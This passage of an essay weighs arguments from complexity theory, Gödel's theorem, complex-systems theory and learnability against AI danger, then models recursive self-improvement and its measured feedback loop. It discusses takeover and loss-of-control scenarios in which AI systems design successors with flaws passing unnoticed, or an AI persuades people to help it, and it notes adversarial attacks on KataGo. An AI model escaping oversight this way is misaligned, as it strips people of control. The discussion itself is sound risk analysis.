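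| Finding the shortest round trip, where costs behave like distances | A trip at most about 1.5 times as long as the best, with the methods known so far |
| Meeting as many constraints as possible from a list, each of which offers three ways to meet it | Seven-eighths of the constraints, and no better if P ≠ NP |
| Finding the largest group of people who all know one another | No fixed fraction of the largest group, if P ≠ NP |

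The guarantee for round trips, which Nautilus' *One-Way Salesman Finds Fast Path Home* also reports, is much weaker than the 0.05% that researchers achieved on the world tour. Methods often do far better in practice than anyone can guarantee. But the last two rows show that heuristics are not always enough.

An approximation's usefulness also depends on the task. A delivery route that is 0.05% longer than the shortest possible route still gets the parcels delivered, but a chip that meets seven-eighths of its design constraints may not work at all, and a mathematical proof with one false step is invalid.

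These guarantees, like the theorems about chess, concern the worst inputs. A critic needs to know about *average-case hardness*, which is how difficult a problem is on typical inputs from a particular source. Difficulty can vary enormously with the source, as it does for *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple constraints can all be true together. Gwern cites a planning program that solved a satellite-scheduling example with 70 million constraints in 14.5 seconds. Yet solvers can struggle to show that a randomly generated list with fewer than 1,000 variables has no solution. The random list has hardly any of the regularities that a solver can exploit in the satellite example.

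*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* gives the hardness of satisfiability as one reason to doubt what AI can achieve in mathematics. For that reason to hold, one would also have to show that the questions mathematicians care about are more like the random list than the satellite schedule.

An agent that can choose its problem will often pick an easier one. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse where engineers put lines or barcodes on the floor because the robots navigate poorly. But scientists can't always choose an easier problem. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, accepts that much of science and technology has concentrated on processes whose outcomes people can calculate without following every step. But he thinks that in studying nature we often have to face other problems, for which neither an AI nor anyone else has a shortcut.

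Opponents can deliberately choose hard cases. Gwern mentions a popular method of sorting data that is usually fast, but that an attacker can slow down badly by supplying the worst possible input. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues similarly trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games, and a strong amateur learned to beat KataGo the same way. People defending themselves against an AI might find similar weaknesses. However, human players do not usually fall for the trick, so KataGo's weakness was not a result of Go's complexity, and better training might remove it.

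A proof of P ≠ NP would show that no fast method can closely approximate the worst cases of many problems, but *Respect the P v NP Problem* explains why such a proof is so hard to find. It would have to rule out every fast method, including those that do not search for a solution or make any obvious sense. For instance, to find out whether some group of *k* people all know one another, a method might turn the list of acquaintances into a table of numbers, calculate quantities called eigenvalues from the table, and answer according to the gap between two of them. That particular method does not work, but the proof would have to exclude all the others too. Even with a proof, typical cases might still be easy.

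For now, the best evidence that a task is hard is that capable people have tried for a long time and failed. This evidence is useful but has often been misleading. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* says that someone asked whether people could design a modern computer chip without an impossible amount of trial and error might well have guessed no. But successes can mislead too, because people hear more about hard problems that somebody solved than about those everyone gave up on.

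A critic who cites complexity as a reason not to fear AI would need to name a task that an AI would have to complete to cause a catastrophe. The task would have to be hard in the cases that actually arise, and an almost correct solution would have to be useless. Breaking a well-designed cipher may meet the last two conditions, but an attacker can often get the information another way. The same commenter allows that some destructive technology might depend on a truly intractable problem, and treats the success of human engineers as only weak evidence against that possibility.

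## The brain: does human thinking go beyond computation?

The limits on computation would give people an advantage over machines only if those limits did not apply to human thought. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that they do not, and the physicist Roger Penrose expanded the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Faizal and colleagues used this argument when they claimed that no algorithm could reproduce the universe.

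### A truth the machine cannot prove

Lucas and Penrose start from Gödel's theorem. Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system *F* that can express arithmetic and construct a true statement that *F* cannot prove. He gave every formula and every proof in *F* a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about whole numbers. He then used a trick like Kleene's recipe to build a sentence of arithmetic, *G*, that is true exactly when *F* has no proof of *G*.

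Suppose *F* is consistent and has a proof of *G*. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and *F* can reproduce any finite calculation, so *F* also proves that this proof exists. That amounts to proving the opposite of *G*, and a consistent system cannot prove both. So if *F* is consistent, it has no proof of *G*. This is what *G* states, so *G* is true.

Lucas turned this into an argument about minds:

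1. Suppose some program produces exactly the statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician can establish.
2. Those statements are the theorems of a formal system *F*, because a program can list them.
3. *F* has a Gödel sentence *G*, which *F* cannot prove.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that the program cannot produce, which contradicts step 1.

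The same steps work against any program, so Lucas concluded that no machine can equal a human mind. Even if a program simulated every nerve cell in a brain, Gödel's theorem would still apply to the list of its conclusions, provided that the list contained no contradiction.

### Would we know our own consistency?

The standard reply is that step 4 fails. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true. *F* can prove that conditional statement too, so it gives the mathematician no advantage. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician must also know that *F* is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared.

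Most mathematicians are confident that a short list of familiar axioms will never lead to a contradiction. But the *F* in Lucas's argument describes everything a human mathematician could ever establish. It might be billions of lines of code long, and nobody could tell by reading it whether the program would ever produce a contradiction.

The record of careful logicians gives the mathematician little reason to argue instead, "My own thinking is consistent, and *F* matches my thinking, so *F* is consistent." Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that it contained a contradiction. Alonzo Church published a new system of logic in 1932, and within three years two of his students, one of them Kleene, had proved it inconsistent. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) notes that cognitive scientists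 know humans are not infallible, and that strong evidence also counts against the assumption that people reason only by formal rules.

If mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves, a program that matched them would too, and Gödel's theorem would not apply to either. Turing made a similar point in 1947, when he said that the theorems limit machines that never make mistakes but leave open how intelligent a machine could be if it made some.

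Penrose tried to avoid the problem in his 1994 book. Suppose I believe that I am the program *F*, and I am sure that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. Then whatever follows from *F* together with the belief "I am *F*" must also be true. Call this enlarged system *F*′. I can see that *F*′ is sound, and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true. But I reached this conclusion by using *F* and the belief that I am *F*, so *F*′ would have to prove its own Gödel sentence, which it cannot do. Penrose concluded that I cannot be *F*.

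The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from a thinker's certainty of being sound, and arises whether or not the thinker is a program. An example is the sentence "Penrose does not believe this sentence", which resembles one that C. H. Whiteley used against Lucas in 1962. If Penrose believed it, he would believe something false. Since he is certain that he believes only truths, he can conclude that he does not believe it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so he now believes it after all. He can avoid the contradiction by giving up the certainty, which a machine can do as easily as a person.

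Gödel pointed out in 1951 that a weaker conclusion follows from his theorem: either the human mind can do more mathematics than any machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. He hoped the first was true, but no one has ruled out the second.

Penrose's argument also requires the brain to contain something that computes what no Turing machine can. Ordinary quantum effects would not be enough, because a computer can reproduce them, given enough time. He suggested that unknown physics linking quantum mechanics and gravity operates in microtubules, tiny tubes inside nerve cells. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states this requires would last at most about 10^-13 seconds in a warm brain, whereas nerve cells take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Supporters of Penrose's theory dispute the calculation and arrive at around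 10^-4 seconds, which is still shorter than a nerve impulse. If Penrose were right, engineers might build devices that used the same physics, and those machines would not be bound by the limits of Turing machines either.

Even a sound version of the argument would need another step to support premise 3. It would show that people can see the truth of statements like *G* and machines can't, but nobody has described a conflict in which that ability would make people safer.

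### Can anyone write a model of a brain?

A different argument accepts that the brain obeys ordinary physics but denies that anyone could write a program to match it. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that this makes human-level AI mathematically impossible. The book, by the founder of an AI company and a philosopher, came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Slightly condensed, the argument is:

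1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI at least as intelligent as a human.
2. The only way to build one is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

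Landgrebe and Smith then extend the argument to runaway growth in machine intelligence. An AI would have to start this growth by designing a machine more intelligent than itself, and at first it would need to persuade people to help. The two think only an AGI could do that, so they tell their readers to relax.

They call AGI "impossible" in the sense that mathematics permanently rules it out, as it rules out a program that solves the halting problem. They compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine and doubt that any machine will ever match even the general abilities of a crow.

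Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean something more specific than a complicated system. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) collects seven features of complex systems from their book. He also argues that software can already have features of this kind, especially while engineers are training a neural network. The table shows his examples beside the seven features.

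| Feature | What it means | Simon's example in software |
|---|---|---|
| Change and evolution | Parts come and go, and the system's boundaries and types of interaction shift | A network's internal settings change during training |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different parts do different jobs, and may change jobs | Layers of a network have different functions |
| Force overlay | All four basic forces of physics act together | Arguably, an equivalent inside a simulated world |
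| Non-ergodic behaviour | Averaging over the system's possible states does not predict its path | Training often gets stuck in one of many imperfect solutions |
| Drivenness | A reliable energy source keeps the system from settling down | Arguably, an equivalent inside a simulated world such as the Game of Life |
| Context-dependence | The border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing | "Attention" mechanisms let a network take account of context |
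| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later | Training can be chaotic or nearly so |

Some of these examples fit only loosely. For example, a network that takes account of the surrounding words does not have a shifting border the way a living cell does. But to use this difference as an argument against AI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that intelligence depends on the feature the software lacks. Simon points out that the goal is a system with human-level intelligence, which need not be as complex as a human.

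### No known method, or no possible method?

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, says in the paper *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that this premise could mean either that mathematicians currently know no method for modelling complex systems or that no such method could ever exist. He thinks that the book asserts the second but gives evidence only for the first.

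Turing's proof about the halting problem is an example of the kind of evidence that is missing here, because it rules out every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of. Landgrebe and Smith instead examine existing types of model and explain why each falls short. They argue that future mathematics could succeed only through a discovery even more far-reaching than calculus, which they say physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought impossible. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He also found that a textbook on complex systems, on which Landgrebe and Smith rely heavily, describes those systems as algorithmic and rejects the view that nobody will ever understand them.

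The comparison with perpetual motion fails for a similar reason. A perpetual-motion machine would break a known law of physics, either the conservation of energy or the law that heat does not flow by itself from cold to hot, but no known law forbids a computer from matching a brain. Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains obey physics, so if the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, a large enough computer with the right starting data could reproduce one. They describe a shortage of workable equations and exact data, which may be severe but does not make the task provably impossible, as solving the halting problem is.

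One of their arguments also covers approximate models. Rapaport quotes their claim that any approximation of a complex system will fail because its results "deviate exponentially from reality". He takes this to suggest that complete models belong to the class NP, but exponentially growing errors are a sign of chaos, whereas NP concerns how quickly a computer can check a solution. As a point about chaos, the claim is true of long forecasts of a chaotic system's exact path, but it does not follow that a machine must make such forecasts to be intelligent.

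### How accurate a model does intelligence need?

Simon distinguishes copying a particular system from making another of the same type. Nobody can model a particular hurricane well enough to predict the minute it will reach land, but meteorologists can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a program might think about as well as people do even if it can't predict what a particular person will say. Someone who hopes to live on as a digital copy may need more than this, since a copy that soon behaved differently might not count as the same person, but an engineer who wants an intelligent machine only needs one of the right type.

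The machine might not resemble a brain. Rapaport argues that AI researchers want to reproduce what the brain achieves, by whatever method works. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked that people can fly although they still do not understand feathers. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who have shown that no ladder is long enough to reach the moon but have overlooked rockets.

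The third premise, that building such a system requires a predictive model of it, is also doubtful. Evolution produced human brains without any equations. Engineers train neural networks without first modelling how the finished network will behave, and they often cannot explain its behaviour afterwards. Landgrebe and Smith reject brain emulation and machine evolution as routes to AGI, but that conclusion again rests on the fourth premise.

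In an earlier paper, they developed another argument, which Simon calls the argument from coping. They argue that people cope with complex systems such as the weather, the economy and each other, but that a machine could do so only by modelling those systems accurately, which is impossible. They conclude that no machine can cope as well as people do.

Simon asks what coping means here. Nobody copes with a hurricane by understanding it perfectly, and computer models, though flawed, are among the best tools people have for dealing with one. If rough models are enough for coping, a machine can use them too, and if they aren't, people don't cope either. The argument therefore relies on a higher standard for machines than for humans.

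Rapaport finds the same double standard in the book's treatment of driverless cars. The book says they need the kind of reliability that only a mathematical proof can give, but human drivers have no such proof. A sensible test would compare the number of serious accidents that human drivers and driverless cars have. He adds that ignoring detail often makes action possible. Tracking every atom of gas in a balloon, for example, would teach a balloonist a great deal but would not help them fly it.

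Simon makes one of the weaker objections. He cites two NASA missions, one that struck a small asteroid and one that brought back a sample from a different asteroid, as signs that people can usually find a good enough approximation when they want one. But the paths of spacecraft and asteroids are among the simplest things physicists predict, and Landgrebe and Smith could reply that those are exactly the systems for which mathematical models work.

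Language is a better test. Rapaport quotes the book's claim that it is "impossible to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network that responds suitably in any given conversation. He thought in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond suitably, though he denied that it understood anything and doubted that networks of that kind would reach human-level intelligence by themselves. If he is right that it understands nothing, the book may still be right about minds. But because the book offers reassurance about the danger from AI, misjudging what machines can do in conversation is a serious fault.

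### Danger without general intelligence

AI could be dangerous even if no machine ever matches human intelligence in every respect. A machine can be far better than people at one dangerous task without being good at everything. People could direct such a machine at a target, or leave it running with too few checks. They could also hand so much work to machines that they forget how to do it themselves, and then a failure could be disastrous even if the machines had no goals of their own.

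In their introduction, Landgrebe and Smith list other writers who doubt the runaway scenario, and they quote a warning of this type from one of them, the philosopher Shannon Vallor. She expects more trouble from programs that "aren't smart enough to avoid wreaking havoc on complex human institutions" than from robot overlords. Rapaport makes a related point about puns and emergencies, which Landgrebe and Smith use as examples of what computers will mishandle. He says a machine that failed to understand a pun might still rule the world.

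For premise 3, the dispute about brains matters less than the assumption that only a machine with all the abilities of a human could cause a catastrophe. Without that assumption, "there is nothing to fear" does not follow from "AGI is impossible". The book's argument for the assumption concerns an AI that needs people's help to build its successors. It does not cover catastrophes that begin with people misusing a narrower system.

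### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues rely on complexity theory instead. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they claim to prove that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They describe the idea that cognition is a form of computation as a useful tool for studying cognition, and do not hold that human thought goes beyond computation. They criticise the plan to produce an artificial mind by training a machine on records of human behaviour.

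They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a source *D*. Each example pairs a situation with something a human did in it. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, that does slightly better than guessing. In symbols, for a situation *s* drawn from *D*,

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*(*s*)] ≥ |*B*(*s*)| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*(*s*) is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the size of the situation's description. If 2 out of 100 possible replies would be human-like, random guessing succeeds 2% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε(*n*). The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr Ingenia's method can sometimes fail to find such a program, as long as its chance of success also shrinks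 no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

This is a weak requirement, so a proof that no fast method can meet it would be impressive. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We are given a source of examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit answer, and promised that either a short, fast program always predicts the answer from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, on standard assumptions.

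The rest of the proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method for finding a program that beats guessing.
2. Give her method the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, as if they were situations and human responses.
3. Test the program that it finds on new examples.
4. If the program predicts noticeably better than a coin, a good short program exists. If repeated attempts all fail, none does.
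5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so Dr Ingenia cannot have such a method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in step 2. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to examples from any source that a fast program could generate, whether or not humans behave like that. So the proof shows that no fast method can learn from *every* such source. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed patterns are too hard to learn from examples. The proof does not address whether human behaviour is one of them.

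Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto also shows that the proof would rule out tasks machines can already do. It uses no facts about human behaviour, so replacing "human behaviour" with "labels on photographs" leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then imply that no machine can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but machines have done this well since 2012. It would also imply that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey is intractable, when it is trivial.

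Human behaviour has much structure that a learner can exploit. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. Iris van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only sources that a fast program can sample, not completely arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is much too weak, because it still allows sources that scramble their answers with a cryptographic function designed to resist prediction. It also allows sources of meaningless text.

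A defender could answer that people *can* carry out such scrambling, since a person with a pencil can follow almost any algorithm. Guerzhoy finds this answer incomplete. People have limited working memory, so they write down intermediate steps, and a machine trained on those steps may learn the task much more easily. Without those steps in the data, the task may become impossible but also uninteresting. For instance, nobody can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, and no one thinks that this stops a machine from being intelligent.

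The engineer's choice of method matters too. Every learning method has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure suited to natural images. A method with a suitable bias might learn human behaviour quickly even if it failed on most other sources. When van Rooij presented the theorem in a talk reported by the Dutch journal Neerlandistiek (2024), she said that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", which leaves room for a suitable bias. This qualified claim is easier to defend than the claim that human-like AI is intractable, because engineers routinely make such assumptions.

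Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. There may be no good method for learning human behaviour, or nobody may ever find one. In another paper, van Rooij and Guest still warn psychologists that AI systems cannot scale and are "decoys", which resemble minds without being minds. That warning may be right about psychology, but it needs evidence about people and current machines, which the theorem does not provide.

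Children are also a problem for the stronger claim. They learn to behave like humans in a few years, from far fewer examples than Dr Ingenia could draw. If cognition is a form of computation, some computation can do this, presumably because evolution has given children the right biases. The theorem about arbitrary sources does not rule out engineers discovering those biases, though they may not be able to.

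### What recent results in mathematics test

Lucas and Penrose thought human insight was most clearly beyond machines in mathematics, where machines have recently improved very quickly. FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a set of difficult math problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch had corrected the set in June after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so earlier scores are not strictly comparable.

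Unlike benchmark problems, research problems have no known answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. They include a proof of one special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have had very little time to examine them.

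None of this refutes the logic of the Lucas–Penrose argument. No test score could, because any finite list of answers is computable: a program could print it. A proof that Lean accepts is by definition a proof within a formal system, so it cannot show that a machine can prove more than a formal system can.

But the results do make the argument less important in practice. If mathematicians had an insight that no machine could share, and it helped them with ordinary research, we would expect machines to fall far behind on research-level problems, but they have not done so on Tier 4. Nearly all published theorems can in principle be proved from a standard set of axioms, so any advantage humans may have in recognising Gödel sentences seldom affects mathematicians' work. A defender of Penrose can still say that the machine lacks understanding, or that it learned from ideas people supplied, but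 neither reply shows that people have an ability that would protect them from it.

These results count less against Landgrebe and Smith. They discuss the success of DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go and say that machines can outperform people in confined settings with fixed rules. A mathematical problem with a checkable answer is such a setting, although a much larger one than Go. Testing their view would require observing how machines perform over long periods among people and events that do not follow fixed rules.

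The Tier 4 results also don't affect the theorem in van Rooij and colleagues' paper or Guerzhoy's objection to it. The theorem concerns imitating human behaviour across all kinds of situation, while Tier 4 tests only whether an answer is correct. Developers also train mathematical systems by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, so the systems do not have to learn everything by copying people. A machine trained this way can become better than humans at a task, including tasks more dangerous than mathematics, without learning to behave like a human.

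## AI that designs better AI

AI research differs from the other jobs at which machines may overtake people because a machine that did it well could help to build a better machine. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. Researchers now call the process *recursive self-improvement*. It can involve a program rewriting its own code, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that it can also involve a whole research organisation, with AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres each doing part of the work.

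### Why speed would be dangerous

A fast loop would leave people little time to react. At present a developer can study a model, find that it misbehaves and try to fix it before a much more capable model arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the loss of time by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

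If AI systems designed their successors with little human involvement, people might also lose control of them, because a flaw could pass from one generation to the next unnoticed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might make loss of control more likely. According to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 20 of 25 AI experts in a 2025 survey rated automated AI research a "severe and urgent" risk.

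A catastrophe could begin without a loop of AI designing better AI. Karnofsky, for example, argues that very large numbers of machines with human-like skills would be enough. But many people who expect superintelligence soon think such a loop will produce it, so a firm limit on self-improvement would undermine their forecasts.

### Naam's arithmetic

Ramez Naam aimed his argument from complexity mainly at this loop. He assumed that the difficulty of designing an AI grows with the square of its intelligence. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

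This figure assumes that a system of level *I* does *I* units of research in one unit of time, and that designing a level-*I* system takes *I*² units of research. In one unit of time, an AI of level 2 does 2 units of research, enough to design a system of level √2, or about 1.41. The successor's level is about 70% of its designer's, so the process does not lead to runaway improvement.

The example gives the AI much less time than its makers had. By the same rule, the human team, at level 1, needed four units of time to build an AI of level 2. With the same amount of time, the AI would do 8 units of research and reach level 2.83, 41% above its own level.

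In a follow-up post, Naam assumed that a level-1 designer can build a level-2 system, and Paul Baumbart, a reader of his blog, plotted what would happen next. Naam concluded that "almost any non-linear difficulty in boosting intelligence means that no runaway occurs". For example, suppose the research needed to design a system grows with the square of its level, and every generation gets four units of time and starts from nothing. The levels then run 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on, approaching 4 but never passing it, because designing another level-4 system takes 16 units of research, which is all a level-4 system can do in the time.

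### If each generation keeps the last one's work

Engineers begin with the previous design, and an AI could begin with its predecessor's code, data and records of failed experiments. Suppose, then, that each system builds on the research already done. Reaching level *I* takes *I*^*k* units of research in total, where *k* measures how steeply the difficulty rises, and a system of level *I* still does research at rate *I*.

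Raising the level by a small amount d*I* costs *kI*^(*k*−1) d*I*, and in a short time d*t* the system does *I* d*t* units of research. Setting the two equal gives

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^(2−*k*) / *k*

The level grows exponentially when *k* is 1, faster than exponentially when *k* is below 1, and more slowly when *k* is above 1. The table shows how long a system that starts at level 1 takes to reach higher levels. One unit of time is how long the system initially takes to do one unit of research.

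| *k* | Type of growth | Time to level 2 | Time to level 10 | Time to level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | Faster than exponential | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Exponential | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 | Linear | 2 | 18 | 198 |
| 3 | Slower than linear | 4.5 | 149 | 15,000 |

With *k* = ½, the formula reaches infinity after one unit of time. No real machine could do that. Physical limits would slow the growth at some point, but those limits are far above what present hardware can do.

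Naam is right that squared difficulty (*k* = 2) prevents an explosion in this model, because each level takes as long as the one before. But growth doesn't stop, and no system designs a worse successor. Naam also considered exponential difficulty, which brings growth much closer to a halt. If the difficulty of reaching level *I* is *e*^*I*, going from level 1 to 2 takes about three units of time and going from 10 to 11 takes about 3,600.

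"Level" here means only the ability to do AI research. A system ten times better at that might be just slightly better at running a factory.

### More machines, and waiting for experiments

Gwern objects that Naam assumes fixed resources. The equation above makes the same assumption. Suppose that *k* = 2 but developers keep adding hardware and running more copies, which share the work without loss. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power available for running AI systems grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. In the long run, the level would grow by the same factor each year, so its growth would be exponential instead of linear. With *k* = 3, it would grow by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

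Better AI may also earn the money for more hardware. If the number of copies rises in proportion to the AI's level, *I*, the rate of work grows as *I*² instead of *I*, and the borderline for an explosion moves from *k* = 1 to *k* = 2, the value in Naam's example.

However, copies of an AI can seldom split work without wasting some effort. If a thousand researchers all try the same idea, they make only one discovery. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, mentions a later post by Naam arguing that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

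Experiments are a harder obstacle to remove. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which takes chips and time however clever they are. If waiting for experiments took up a tenth of the original research time and nobody could shorten the wait, even instant thinking would make research only ten times faster. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when Claude wrote so much code that human review became the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the model, a permanent cap on the rate of work rules out an explosion for any *k*. With *k* = 1, for example, growth becomes linear.

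Such a cap may not be permanent, because developers can buy more chips and a better researcher may learn the same thing from fewer or smaller experiments.

Each round of AI designing better AI also takes some minimum time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity at a definite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training a new model always takes at least a month, the level in the case of *k* = ½ never becomes infinite, but each month's level is roughly proportional to the square of the last. That is still faster than exponential growth, so the minimum time would do little to give people time to prepare.

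### Benthall's limit on learning without new data

*Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall's reply to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives a different reason for doubt. Benthall argues that the feared scenario depends on an AI modifying itself to get rapidly better at predicting its environment. He models the AI as a Bayesian reasoner, which gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. Such an AI can rewrite its code to adjust the probabilities faster, but the data still limit how much it can learn.

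To illustrate the limit, suppose we want to know how often a slightly bent coin lands heads, and we have seen 100 tosses. Our estimate will typically be wrong by about five percentage points. Better reasoning won't reduce that error if the tosses are all we have to go on. To halve it, we need 400 tosses. Benthall concludes that people should worry less about self-improving AI and more about who is allowed to collect and store data.

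When he posted the paper on LessWrong, a commenter replied that he had shown only that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which few people dispute. We can infer little about the danger from an upper bound unless it is near present ability. If it is far above human level, a machine could pass us long before reaching it. Another commenter pointed out that the paper calls its reasoning "not a decisive argument against the possibility of an intelligence explosion".

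Current systems do not seem to be near the bound. They need far more training data than people do, which suggests that better methods could learn more from the same data, though part of the difference may come from what evolution built into human brains. Weather forecasting provides a precedent for better methods, since neural networks needed far fewer past records than an older method would have.

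Benthall's argument also covers only self-modification. An AI that helps run a research laboratory can order new measurements, but it can't get them all at once, which gives his point some force today. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that developers can generate practice problems in mathematics and programming almost without limit, because a computer can check the answers. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess in four hours by playing in a simulated environment. But nobody can produce reliable data on the long-term effects of a drug that way. Progress in such fields may have to wait for slow observations or for methods that learn from much less data.

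### Measuring the loop

The growth model shows where the borderline is, but we need evidence to find out which side of it AI research is on. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same.

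They follow an improvement round the loop:

1. More research effort makes training algorithms more efficient, so that a given amount of computing produces a better model.
2. More efficient algorithms make models more capable.
3. More capable models add to research effort.

For each step, they consider what economists call an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when input rises by 1%. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, each trip round the loop produces a larger percentage improvement than the one that started it, and progress accelerates by itself. If the product is below 1, the effect of each improvement dies away. In the simple model above, the product is 1/*k*, so the borderline is again *k* = 1.

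For the first step, Cunningham and colleagues use an elasticity of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index, so the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research about 15% more productive.

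They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, the product is about 0.6 and *k* is about 1.7.

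The 9% is probably too high. People are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and employs Cunningham, had judged an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions (METR, 2026). Research needs chips as well as labour, so engineers who are four times as productive would not produce four times as much research.

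But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research inputs still only triple, the elasticity in the first step doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below 9%. If inputs have grown faster as well, the threshold goes back up. The calculation depends too heavily on these estimates to settle the matter. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call it "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did.

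An acceleration could also be real but brief. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, and then progress slows. Some parts of AI development have limited room for improvement in any case. If the code that runs a chip's calculations already achieves half the chip's maximum speed, improving the code can at most double its speed.

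The Decoder describes a small test of whether AI can improve AI training. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 steps they made training 33 times faster, and each 1% speedup took roughly 16 hours of human work. METR then had six AI models try to improve an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. The test covers one narrow task and is weak evidence about how AI would do on less optimised code.

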